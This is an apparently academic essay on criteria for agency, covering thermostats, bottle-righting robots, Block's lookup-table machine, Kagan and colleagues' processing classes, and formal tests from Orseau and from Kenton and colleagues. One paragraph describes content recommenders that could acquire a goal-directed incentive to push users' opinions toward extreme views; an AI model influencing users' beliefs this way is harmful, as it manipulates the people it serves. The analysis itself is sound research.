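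This is a fair point about where the torpedo's goal came from and who has reason to be disappointed if it misses, but it is less convincing about what the torpedo does. The torpedo will still turn when the ship turns, even if its makers are all dead by the time somebody fires it. Whether that is enough to make the goal the torpedo's own depends on what else ownership requires. For Nahas, it requires a way of life, which only organisms have.

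### Goal-directed systems that are not agents

One can also accept that feedback systems pursue goals but deny that this makes them agents, and Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea hold a view of this kind in *Agency as Internal Control*. They recognise goal-directedness by two signs. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after being knocked off it, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile shows both. It climbs over stones and pushes through grass, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts. Polarised light from the sky guides it. Experimenters demonstrated this by fitting beetles with shields that blocked their view upwards, which left the beetles unable to find their way.

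Because the guiding field can lie outside the system, as it does for the beetle, goal-directedness is common on this account. Babcock and McShea even allow that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, with gravity as its guide. Agency requires both the guiding part and the guided part to lie inside the system. They compare a swimmer whom a current drags away from the shore with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move away from the beach, but only the second moves because something within her directs her limbs. Agency comes in degrees, and a system roughly has more of it when it has more layers of parts that direct other parts. A bacterium has a little and a beetle has much more. Our heating controller, in which one reading governs one boiler, would presumably come near the bottom.

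Ranking a thermostat near the bottom fits the common reluctance to call it an agent, but other results are stranger. Because outside guidance takes control away from the organism, on this measure a bacterium wandering aimlessly without a food gradient has more agency than one climbing towards food, even though the wandering one will starve. A hurricane also has some agency, since its rotating mass directs the eye and the wall around it. Babcock and McShea welcome both conclusions. But if an agent pursues goals by acting on information about its surroundings, taking that information away can hardly make it more of an agent. They seem to be measuring something closer to independence. Their main claim, that only some goal-directed systems are agents, does not depend on this measure of agency.

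### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Our feedback controller did well without any information about the weather. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's famous 1970 result is much narrower than their paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which our controller may seem to contradict.

In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy, the average uncertainty about it in bits. If a heater keeps a room at 20 °C every day of the year, the entropy is zero. It is also zero if the heater keeps the room at 40 °C, because entropy measures how much the temperature varies, not whether it is desirable. According to the theorem as restated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026),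 a regulator that is as simple as possible among the best ones must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, the regulator's actions mirror the system's states, perhaps with some states lumped together. The original version also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) observe in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby show only that some good regulators are models, namely those that are not "unnecessarily complex". Suppose a house has a gas boiler and an electric heater of equal power, and on cold days the regulator tosses a coin to decide which to use. The room stays at 20 °C either way, so this regulator is as good as any. But its action no longer depends on the weather alone, so it does not mirror the weather in the required sense. The theorem does not rule out this regulator,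 but implies that a simpler one would do as well.

The theorem establishes a match between states and actions, which a row of switches could provide. It doesn't show, even for the simplest regulators, that anything that controls its surroundings well must carry a representation of them and use it to predict what will happen, though people often read it that way. Conant and Ashby themselves overreached when they concluded that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, mention Braitenberg vehicles as counterexamples. These are simple carts with sensors wired more or less directly to their motors. They seem to seek or avoid a light, although no part of them models it.

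Virgo and colleagues rescue a version of the slogan by changing what counts as having a model. Their agent may see only part of its environment. An observer first chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent state x and environment state y that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set R of these combinations is closed, in the sense that once agent and environment are in R they never leave it. The observer can then interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states

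ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

The theorem is that, after each action and sensor reading, the belief attributed to the agent's new state includes every environment state that is still possible. The agent may forget things, but it never wrongly rules out a state. Conversely, if the attributed beliefs update in this way and always imply success, the agent is a good regulator.

An on–off thermostat illustrates this in a room that warms by one degree per time step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports only whether the room is below 20 °C, and the thermostat switches on if it is and off if it isn't. It succeeds if the room stays between 18 and 21 °C. R can contain "on" with 18 or 19, and "off" with 20 or 21. A thermostat that is on then "believes" that the room is at 18 or 19. It heats, so the room must now be at 19 or 20. If the sensor reports that the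 room is not below 20, the room must be at 20. The thermostat switches off and now "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21, which is true but less precise than the evidence allows. An observer who chose a larger R could attribute even vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat.

The theorem does not require assumptions about simplicity or full knowledge, and it covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature, a device that regulates a room, and even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it one unchanging belief, that things are as they should be and will remain so. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose state changes with every clue. They suggest that what matters is how far a system's internal states are intertwined with its environment, but they do not yet offer a measure of this. Horibe and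 Suzuki add that theorems of this kind start from a successful regulator and do not explain how such a system comes about. The theorem of 2025 therefore cannot be used to identify which regulators are agents. Since a doorstop's single state contributes nothing to regulation, we would also need to know how much a system's internal states contribute.

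## Goals, representations and robustness inside the system

Christian List and Philip Pettit's functional definition of an agent, from their 2011 book *Group Agency*, excludes a doorstop because it requires two kinds of state. Representational states depict how things are in the system's surroundings, and motivational states specify how the system requires them to be. An agent must also be able to process these states together, so that it intervenes when its surroundings don't match the specification. The definition is functional because it identifies the states by what they do, so they could consist of nerve cells, voltages or entries in a company's books.

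A heating controller has a very simple representation and a very simple goal. Its thermometer reading represents the room's temperature, and its setting of 20 degrees specifies what that temperature should be. Pettit's bottle-righting robot has more to keep track of, so it better illustrates the difference between a goal and a representation.

### What the robot pursues and what it registers

Suppose a bottle is lying on its side near the left edge of the table. The robot's goal is for the bottle to stand upright. Its representation is whatever internal state varies with the bottle's position, size and direction and steers the gripper accordingly.

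Now somebody slides the bottle 30 cm to the right after the robot has scanned the table. If the gripper goes to the new place, the robot's internal state is tracking the bottle's position. If the gripper closes on empty air at the old place, the robot has acted on an out-of-date representation. The miss is still evidence about its goal, because a machine that was just waving its gripper about would be unlikely to close it exactly there. If the robot then scans again and reaches for the bottle, it has kept its goal despite the mistake.

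Swapping the object is a different kind of test. If we replace the bottle with a cup and the robot ignores it, the robot distinguishes the two and its goal concerns bottles. If it stands the cup up, it might have the wider goal of setting containers upright, or it might have the narrow goal and have mistaken the cup for a bottle. We faced a similar choice with the torpedo that chased a loudspeaker. Looking inside the robot for a state that differs between cups and bottles helps us choose. If there isn't one, the robot can hardly have a goal that concerns bottles but not cups, since nothing in it registers the difference. If there is one but the gripper's movements don't depend on it, the wider goal is the better description.

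We can also change the goal and keep the representation. If an engineer changes the specification from "upright" to "lying down", the same scanner and gripper should start toppling standing bottles. That single change then alters the robot's behaviour in every scene.

### Two kinds of robustness

Pettit requires goal pursuit to be robust both situationally and internally. It is situationally robust if it persists when circumstances change. Pettit's examples for the robot are changes in the object's size, shape, distance and direction. This requirement rules out lucky hits, like that of the torpedo on a preset course.

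Internal robustness is persistence when details of the system itself change. The robot should still right the bottle with a half-empty battery or a worn wheel, or after an update that makes it scan the table from right to left. We require this because a goal is worth mentioning when many different inner conditions lead to the same end. If the robot succeeded only while all its parts were in one exact condition, describing that condition would explain each success just as well, and mentioning a goal would add nothing. Bennett had a similar complaint about the thermostat, which does one thing by one mechanism.

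Neither kind of robustness can be unlimited. One blocked artery can kill a dog, and the dog was an agent until then.

### A body run from elsewhere

A body can be robust in both ways without being an agent. In Christopher Peacocke's example, a distant controller runs a puppet. If the puppet looked human, stepped round obstacles, answered questions and limped on after somebody damaged its knee, nobody watching would notice that anything was missing.

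The puppet has no state of its own that specifies a goal, and no process that compares such a goal with what its eyes pick up. Its eyes send signals to the controller, which sends back commands. The body contains only sensors, action channels and a radio. Ned Block gives a more everyday example of a relay in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Jones uses a trick he read about in a comic book to play two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so he seems to play brilliantly on both.

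The puppet's distance from its controller doesn't disqualify it as an agent. A robot may run on a computer in the next room, and moving the computer into its chest would leave the information flows unchanged. The robot and its computer together meet List and Pettit's definition wherever the computer is. The puppet and its controller together meet it too, but if the controller is a person with plans of her own, it is more natural to call her the agent and the body her tool, as we do with a crane and its driver. As with feedback in the ordinary puppet, whether the system is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, and we can't determine that by watching the body.

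### A response for every situation

Block's main example has no controller during the conversation. Somebody could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A very large team picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's side is sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds those strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for strings that begin with all three, and so on.

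A machine that gives stored replies, all thought up in advance by a team of people, could converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Block points out that the machine differs from a two-way radio because no signal from the interrogator reaches the people who thought up the replies. He also extends the example from conversation to action. If a robot's senses have finite resolution, they can deliver only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, so a team could in principle store a movement for each sequence.

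Suppose that the bottle-righting robot uses a small lookup table. A bottle can be in 100 positions, point in 8 directions and have 5 sizes, so the table lists a movement for each of 4,000 scenes. The robot has feedback, because when somebody moves the bottle, it looks up a different entry. The code it uses to find an entry even counts as a representation in a thin sense, since the code varies with the scene and guides the movement. But the robot has no state that specifies the goal, and no process that compares such a state with the scene. To make it topple bottles, an engineer would have to rewrite the table entry by entry. A wrong entry would spoil the movement for only one scene, whereas a wrong figure for the length of the arm would spoil every attempt by a robot that calculates its movements.

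The conversational machine finds its reply by matching the sentences typed so far, and nothing in it varies with the things those sentences are about. Even when the interrogator mentions a bottle, the machine has no state that depends on the condition of any bottle.

### Would a large enough table be an agent anyway?

Someone who attributes goals because they help with prediction may not be persuaded. If the table covers every situation, we can predict the robot's behaviour perfectly by assuming that its goal is upright bottles. Pelczar argues similarly, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, that an input–output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. The reply should also appeal to interpretivists, who hold roughly that a system has goals if that is the best interpretation of what it does.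 Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, counts List and Pettit as interpretivists, despite their functional definition.

A robot with a complete table would seem to pursue its goal across changed circumstances, as premise 1 requires. It would then be a counterexample to premise 3, because a list of stored movements would produce the goal pursuit without a goal state or a comparison.

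One answer is that no such table could exist. Block cites George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block is not worried by this. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is merely logically possible is enough to refute it.

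The number of entries a lookup table would need matters a great deal, though, when judging an actual robot. Even our 4,000 scenes make about 10³⁶ sequences of ten. If a robot of ordinary size copes with long sequences of changes in which the right movement depends on the whole sequence, it can't be looking up every sequence, so its behaviour is good evidence that it works out the movements. The tables we could build are easier to expose, because they lack entries for new cases, such as a sixth size of bottle for the table with 4,000 entries.

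The definition could require that a system respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block replies that anyone who adds this requirement has accepted his conclusion, because it is a condition on internal processing. He seems to be right about that, even if one disagrees with him about how much the size of the lookup table matters.

The other answer concerns changes inside the system. The complete table and the calculating robot will do the same thing if we move the bottle, but not if we alter one figure in the program. We can predict the movements of either system equally well by assuming that its goal is upright bottles, but an engineer can't use that assumption to work out what to change. If we attribute goals only to predict behaviour in ordinary conditions, we have no reason to exclude the complete table. If we also want to explain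 or redirect the behaviour, we need to know whether the system contains a goal that we could change.

### Memory and adaptation

The condition that Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose also concerns internal processing, and they intend it to be measurable. Their preprint sorts systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into an output R. In Class I,

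R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t),

where ε is random error that averages zero and α is a gain. The gain may drift over time, but it never depends on the input. Apart from the noise, anyone who knows the gain can work back from the output to the input. The system has no memory. Simple reflexes and ordinary resistors are examples.

In Class II,

R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t),

where 𝒯 is a fixed transformation that may filter or distort the input beyond recovery. These systems have internal states, so their response can depend on past inputs, although the equation shows only the present one and one has to read the past into 𝒯. Kagan and colleagues suggest that type I blindsight may belong here. Patients with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

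In Class III, the transformation itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

R_t = 𝒯_t[I_t] + ε_t
𝒯_{t+1} = 𝒢(𝒯_t, R_t).

The rule 𝒢 takes the current transformation and the latest output and produces the transformation for the next input. A simple example is a doorbell whose gain falls by a tenth of its output at each ring. If someone keeps pressing it with a strength of 1, it rings at 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. The doorbell belongs to Class III, but nobody would say it was pursuing anything. This is consistent with the claim made by Kagan and colleagues, which is only that an agent must be in Class III, not that everything in Class III is an agent.

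Kagan and colleagues simulated three devices to illustrate the classes. The Class I device is a switch with two fixed gains. The Class II device is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. The Class III device is a memristor that also adjusts the strength and baseline of its input according to slow averages of its own past activity. They plotted output against input for a regular wave, tracked the gain as the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, and measured how far the output lagged behind an input that kept changing sign.

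| Device | Output against input | Gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Two fixed levels of response | Constant | None |
| Memristor | A loop that repeats | Settles to a constant | Small and constant |
| Adaptive memristor | A loop that drifts | Rises as the input speeds up | Grows steadily |

The measurements separate the three devices, but Kagan and colleagues chose each one to fit its class. The simulations include nothing that we would already call an agent, so they don't test whether agents belong in Class III. Kagan and colleagues introduce their classes because behaviour can mislead us about what goes on inside a system, yet the simulations compare only inputs with outputs. A look-up table of the adaptive memristor's responses would produce the same drifting loop until its entries ran out.

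The line between Classes II and III depends on what we call a state. The ordinary memristor's response to a given voltage changes as its internal state changes, but Kagan and colleagues count its transformation as fixed because the equations that govern the state stay the same. The equations that govern the adaptive memristor's strength and baseline stay the same too. If we also count strength and baseline as internal states, the adaptive memristor has a fixed transformation and moves to Class II. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who want agency to be an objective feature of a system, independent of the observer's perspective.

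### Two kinds of thermostat

Kagan and colleagues place classical on/off thermostats in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II. In engineering, "bang-bang" control switches between two extremes, so an on/off thermostat would normally count as bang-bang. The most charitable explanation is that they have different switching rules in mind. A thermostat with one threshold switches the heating on below 20 °C and off above it, which requires no memory. Another thermostat might switch the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. At 20 °C, the heating is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down, so this thermostat must store whether the heating is on or off.

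This preserves the distinction between the two thermostats, but it doesn't justify putting the simpler one in Class I. If we know only that it is on, we can't tell whether the temperature is 19 °C or 5 °C. Kagan and colleagues themselves list thresholds among the things a Class II transformation can do. A single threshold has no memory, as Class I requires, but it loses information, which only Class II allows, so the classes combine two distinctions that don't always coincide.

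The simulation doesn't help, because the device that Kagan and colleagues call a thermostatic switch changes its gain on a regular schedule, regardless of its input. It has no feedback and is more like a heater on a timer. Our own heating controller, which set the heating to 1.5 + 0.9 (20 − T), has feedback, but anyone who knows the heating can calculate the temperature. Considered without the room, it seems to belong in Class I, although Kagan and colleagues list feedback control systems under Class II. An improved version that kept raising the heating while any error remained would need memory to accumulate past errors.

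The condition also excludes Pettit's robot if its program is fixed, even though the robot could follow a bottle round the table, recover from a failed grasp and try again without changing its rule. Kagan and colleagues might say that the robot merely reacts, but goal pursuit doesn't seem to require adaptation at every moment. If every adaptive process in a dog's nervous system stopped for ten seconds while it was chasing a ball, we would not conclude that the dog had stopped pursuing the ball during that time. Adaptation is still a good thing to look for, because it makes goal pursuit more robust over time.

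### Agency in many materials

Luciano Floridi and Sanders had already made adaptation a criterion of agency in 2004. They proposed that an agent is interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Pettit's robot is interactive, and it is autonomous if an internal timer can start a scan. With a fixed program it isn't adaptable, so it fails this test for much the same reason it fails to reach Class III.

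The criteria may also be too broad. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three but are not agents. A defender could accept that a tentacle is a minor agent within a larger one. If that seems wrong, it is probably because we think the tentacle's goals are really the octopus's. The three criteria don't mention goals, whereas List and Pettit's definition does.

In 2025 Floridi argued that agency can exist in many materials and forms, a thesis he calls the multiple realisability of agency. He considers current AI a new form of agency, not of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a talk by Floridi, summarises this as a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence. Floridi had already written in 2023 that the ability to act no longer depends on the need to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp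 anything" (quoted by van Lier, who disagrees with part of Floridi's view).

If Floridi is right that an agent need not be intelligent, Block's machine might be an agent even if, as Block says, it has the intelligence of a toaster. The case against calling this lookup table an agent then has to be that it has no goal state and doesn't compare its current state with one, not that it lacks intelligence.

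The thesis supports the view that agency depends on organisation, but it leaves open how similar the organisation has to be. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out one kind of processing but doesn't require any other particular kind. We can treat agency the same way. One robot might store the bottle's position as a pair of coordinates and another as a picture, and both could compare it with a goal.

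Physicists have tried to find out how little organisation a system needs to be an agent. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, calls even a meteorite that hits the Moon an "external agent" if we leave out of our description whatever put it on its course. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, consider this too weak. They also require an agent to organise the information it receives, at least by sorting it into categories, and to use the result in later interactions. A dented stone fails because it only stores information, but they allow that a system of four electrons could have enough structure to pass. Their condition clarifies what a representation is for, but it doesn't require the system to have anything like the robot's specification of how things should be.

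## Testing for agency by changing what actions do

Looking for a goal state inside a system only works if we can open the system and understand what we find. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their colleagues have proposed two formal tests that don't require looking inside. One compares two ways of predicting what a system does. The other changes the consequences of the system's actions and checks whether it starts to follow a different rule. The two tests give different results for some familiar cases, including the thermostat.

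### Device or agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's stances. They consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step, and describe it in two ways. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly does what is best for that goal. Let M_d be the probability of the observed outputs if the system is a device, and M_g their probability if it is an agent. If both descriptions start with equal chances, Bayes' rule gives

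P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

An observer doesn't know which device or goal to expect, so M_d is an average over many devices and M_g is an average over many goals.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device registers only what is in the cell in front of it and which way it last moved. With six kinds of cell and four moves, this makes 24 contexts and 4²⁴ fixed rules, which is more than 10¹⁴. Devices may also be erratic. If the triangle acted T times in some context, and made the four moves a, b, c and d times, that context contributes the factor

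3! a! b! c! d! / (T + 3)!

and M_d is the product of these factors over all contexts.

An agent wants one particular balloon. It makes a best move towards the balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose that every position has exactly one best move, and that T⁺ of the triangle's T moves were best for a given balloon. The probability of the whole walk for that balloon is then

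(1/3)^(T − T⁺) / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T. M_g is the average of this over the four balloons.

### Ten straight steps

Suppose the triangle moves right ten times across open floor towards the red balloon, and each step is the single best move. It has been in one context throughout (an empty cell ahead, last move to the right), so

M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 6/1716 ≈ 0.0035.

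The red balloon gives 1/11. It has a quarter of the weight, and the other balloons can only add to the total, so M_g is at least 1/44, or about 0.023. The probability of agency is therefore at least

0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.87.

For a walk of n steps, the odds in favour of agency are at least (n + 2)(n + 3)/24, so they grow roughly with the square of n.

A toy car rolling across the floor would also get 0.87 if it happened to be pointing at the red balloon. The formula for devices gives no special weight to the obvious rule of carrying on in the same direction. If we give this rule half of the devices' weight, M_d rises to just over 0.5, and the probability of agency for the same walk falls to about 4%. Allowing more goals also lowers the probability without any change in the triangle's walk. With 26 balloons, of which only the red one fits the walk, M_g is 1/286, equal to the original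 M_d, and the probability is 50%. With 100 balloons it is 21%.

Orseau and colleagues tried longer and more varied walks. The table shows −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so a lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 between them means that M_d and M_g differ by a factor of ten.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.001 |
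| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 0.001 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 0.999 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

These results mostly agree with what people would say. The clumsy walk to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed, which is encouraging. The result for the wall-follower is less informative, because one might say it wanted to avoid walls, but the list of goals contained only balloons.

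In another walk, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before it got there. If agents have to keep the same goal, a device scores 64.49 and an agent 92.14, which makes a device about a trillion times as likely. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent's score fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of agency. They accept that the result is subjective, because it depends on what the observer knows and which descriptions the observer considers.

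They also propose a more general version, in which a device counts for less the longer its description is. This explains why we don't say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, since that wish would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the same reasoning, a complete lookup table for righting bottles would be an agent, so this test favours the interpretivist over Block.

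The general version has a technical problem because the possible devices include a program that contains a planner, takes a goal and works out the best moves. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding a fixed-length description of the planner, so beyond a certain point further observation does not strengthen the case for agency. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

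### What the system would have done

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach fails in very simple settings, where every description is short. The approach's own formulas show this. With two possible actions, one context and one goal, M_d and M_g are both 1/(n + 1) after n correct choices, so a mouse could turn right towards its cheese a thousand times and the probability of agency would stay at 50%. The objection is weaker if circumstances vary. If the cheese is on the left five times and on the right five times, and the mouse finds it every time, M_d is 1/36 and M_g is 1/11, which makes agency 77% likely.

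They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything a plumber could fit. The rock may not be the best counterexample, since "it stays where it is" is a shorter description than any that mentions a goal. The toy car is a better one because, like the torpedo on a preset course, it looks just like an agent until we move its target.

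Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does) if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It sets off to the left or right, and with probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose. Otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left, so its chance is

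0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Mechanism variables determine how the object-level variables depend on one another. Here they are the mouse's decision rule and the numbers p and q. The experiment is to change p and q and see whether the decision rule changes too.

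| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the third row, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse should set off to the left to end up on the right. In the fourth row, the two changes cancel out, so it should set off to the right. A mouse that just likes turning right would do as well as a cheese-seeking mouse in the first and last rows, so only the two middle rows would distinguish them.

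The mouse must have a chance to notice the change. The experimenters could keep the new arrangement for many trials and see whether the mouse settles into a new habit. This would be an intervention on a mechanism. If they move the cheese just once, after the mouse has set off, they intervene on an object-level variable. Missing the cheese then would not mean that the mouse had failed the test.

Similar experiments can show whether the mouse wants the cheese or the right-hand square. Suppose the cheese appears half the time, wherever the mouse ends up. Neither the mouse's choice nor the ice then affects its chance of getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to adapt to changes in p, while one that wants to be on the right-hand square will still adapt.

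### Three algorithms

Kenton and colleagues generalise this procedure. In their first algorithm, an experimenter holds all variables but two fixed, changes one and draws an arrow if the other responds. An arrow between mechanisms is "terminal" if it persists when the first variable no longer affects anything else, but disappears when the second no longer has any effects. The arrow from q to the mouse's decision rule is terminal, but the one from p is not, because the mouse cares about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

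The second algorithm identifies the agents. It classes a variable as a decision if the variable's mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and as a utility, something an agent values for its own sake, if the mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The third algorithm works backwards from a diagram of who decides what to the arrows that should appear in experiments, so researchers can use it to check the diagram.

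The first two algorithms provably find the right agents if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.
2. Agents always choose optimally.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
5. Experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

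No real mouse satisfies the second assumption, although weaker conditions are enough to detect a decision if we accept some false alarms. The fourth assumption matters more for a theory of agency. It excludes anything that adapts for the sake of an effect without being an agent, so the proof cannot show that adapting in this way is enough to make something an agent.

The first assumption fails when a robot helps a person and shares her goal, and the algorithms then count the two as one agent. It also fails when two agents affect only each other's payoffs. In Kenton and colleagues' example, the algorithms fail to identify one of the two as an agent and treat its choice as a chance event.

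The procedure can still correct diagrams that people draw by intuition. Tom Everitt, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and others had proposed rewarding content recommenders for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, to stop them from nudging users towards extreme views. In their diagram, such a recommender appeared to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the model learned from data on past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would alter the model and, through it, the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the recommender would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

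If an agent adapts well to changes in its environment, its behaviour also reveals what that environment is like. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt about agents that learn which change an experimenter has made and respond with a nearly optimal policy. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the agent's responses determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility, and optimal responses determine an exact one.

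Suppose experimenters put the mouse's cheese on the left with a probability r that the mouse knows, and otherwise leave its position to chance. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9(1 − r), and the mouse should switch to going left when this falls below one half, at r ≈ 0.44. An observer who knows that the mouse wants cheese, but not the probability q that chance puts it on the right, can work back from the switch to q = 0.5/(1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.9. If the mouse tolerates choices that lower its chance of getting the cheese by up to 2 percentage points, the observer's estimate will lie between 0.87 and 0.94. This result is more informative about the agent than Conant and Ashby's theorem was about regulators, but the observer derives the model from the mouse's behaviour, and that model need not correspond to any one part of the mouse.

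### Thermostats and frozen policies

To test a thermostat this way, we change the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. Our own heating controller does even worse, because it increases the cooling as the room gets colder. It normally holds the room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, but with the heater reversed, the room starts to lose 3 °C an hour.

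They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Developers usually freeze the policy after training, so it cannot adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting policy generally does not. AlphaGo's network could therefore beat nearly everyone at Go without being an agent, although Orseau and colleagues consider it a clear case of one.

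This is a stricter requirement than premise 1, which required only that an agent pursue its goal across a reasonable range of changes. The controller copes with cold spells and open windows, and fails here only when its own action channel is reversed. If someone swapped the nerves to a spider's left and right legs and it then walked in circles until it starved, we would not conclude that it had never been trying to catch flies.

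It can also be unclear whether the rule itself has changed, as with the adaptive memristor of Kagan and colleagues. A frozen program with a memory might record that its last three moves to the left took it right, and switch to moves to the right instead. For goal pursuit, whether the program reaches its goal matters more than whether we call the change a new policy or a new memory.

### Counting in the maker

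If the designers had known about the reversed heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They suggest that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that created it.

Including the process that produced an object helps to separate purpose from accident. A plug that a plumber cut to fit the pipe would not adapt to a wider one, and neither would the rock. But the plumber would have cut a larger plug for a wider pipe, whereas nothing would have supplied a larger rock. The plug blocks the pipe for a reason, which we can't discover by experimenting on the plug alone.

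However, nobody would call the plug an agent. The plug and the plumber pass the test together because the plumber is an agent. The thermostat and its designers likewise pass because the designers are agents, so the result does not capture the feedback loop that distinguishes the thermostat from a plug.

The claim is more interesting when the process involves no designer. In *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), Juel, Comolatti and colleagues evolved simulated creatures, called animats, to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each animat had up to eight on/off nodes. Its wiring stayed the same throughout its life, so only the population could adapt to the task. After each of 30,000 generations, the program copied the more successful animats more often and mutated their genomes. The inner nodes evolved denser connections when the task involved more sizes of block or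 the animats had one sensor instead of two.

By the reasoning of Kenton and colleagues, the evolving population would be the agent and the animat would not. Natural selection would presumably also be an agent, with reproduction as its goal, while an insect with fixed reflexes would not. One can accept this result, but it is surprising for a definition whose main example is a mouse.

Juel and colleagues also analysed what caused each movement, tracing motor states back through earlier states of the sensors and inner nodes. They compared animats that did the same task with one sensor and with two, using only the more successful one-sensor animats. The inner nodes accounted for a larger share of the causes in the one-sensor group, which the researchers attribute to a greater need for memory. An animat can therefore have a frozen policy and still act largely on its own inner states. Selection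 explains why it has its wiring, but to explain why it moves left at a given moment, we need both its wiring and its current state.

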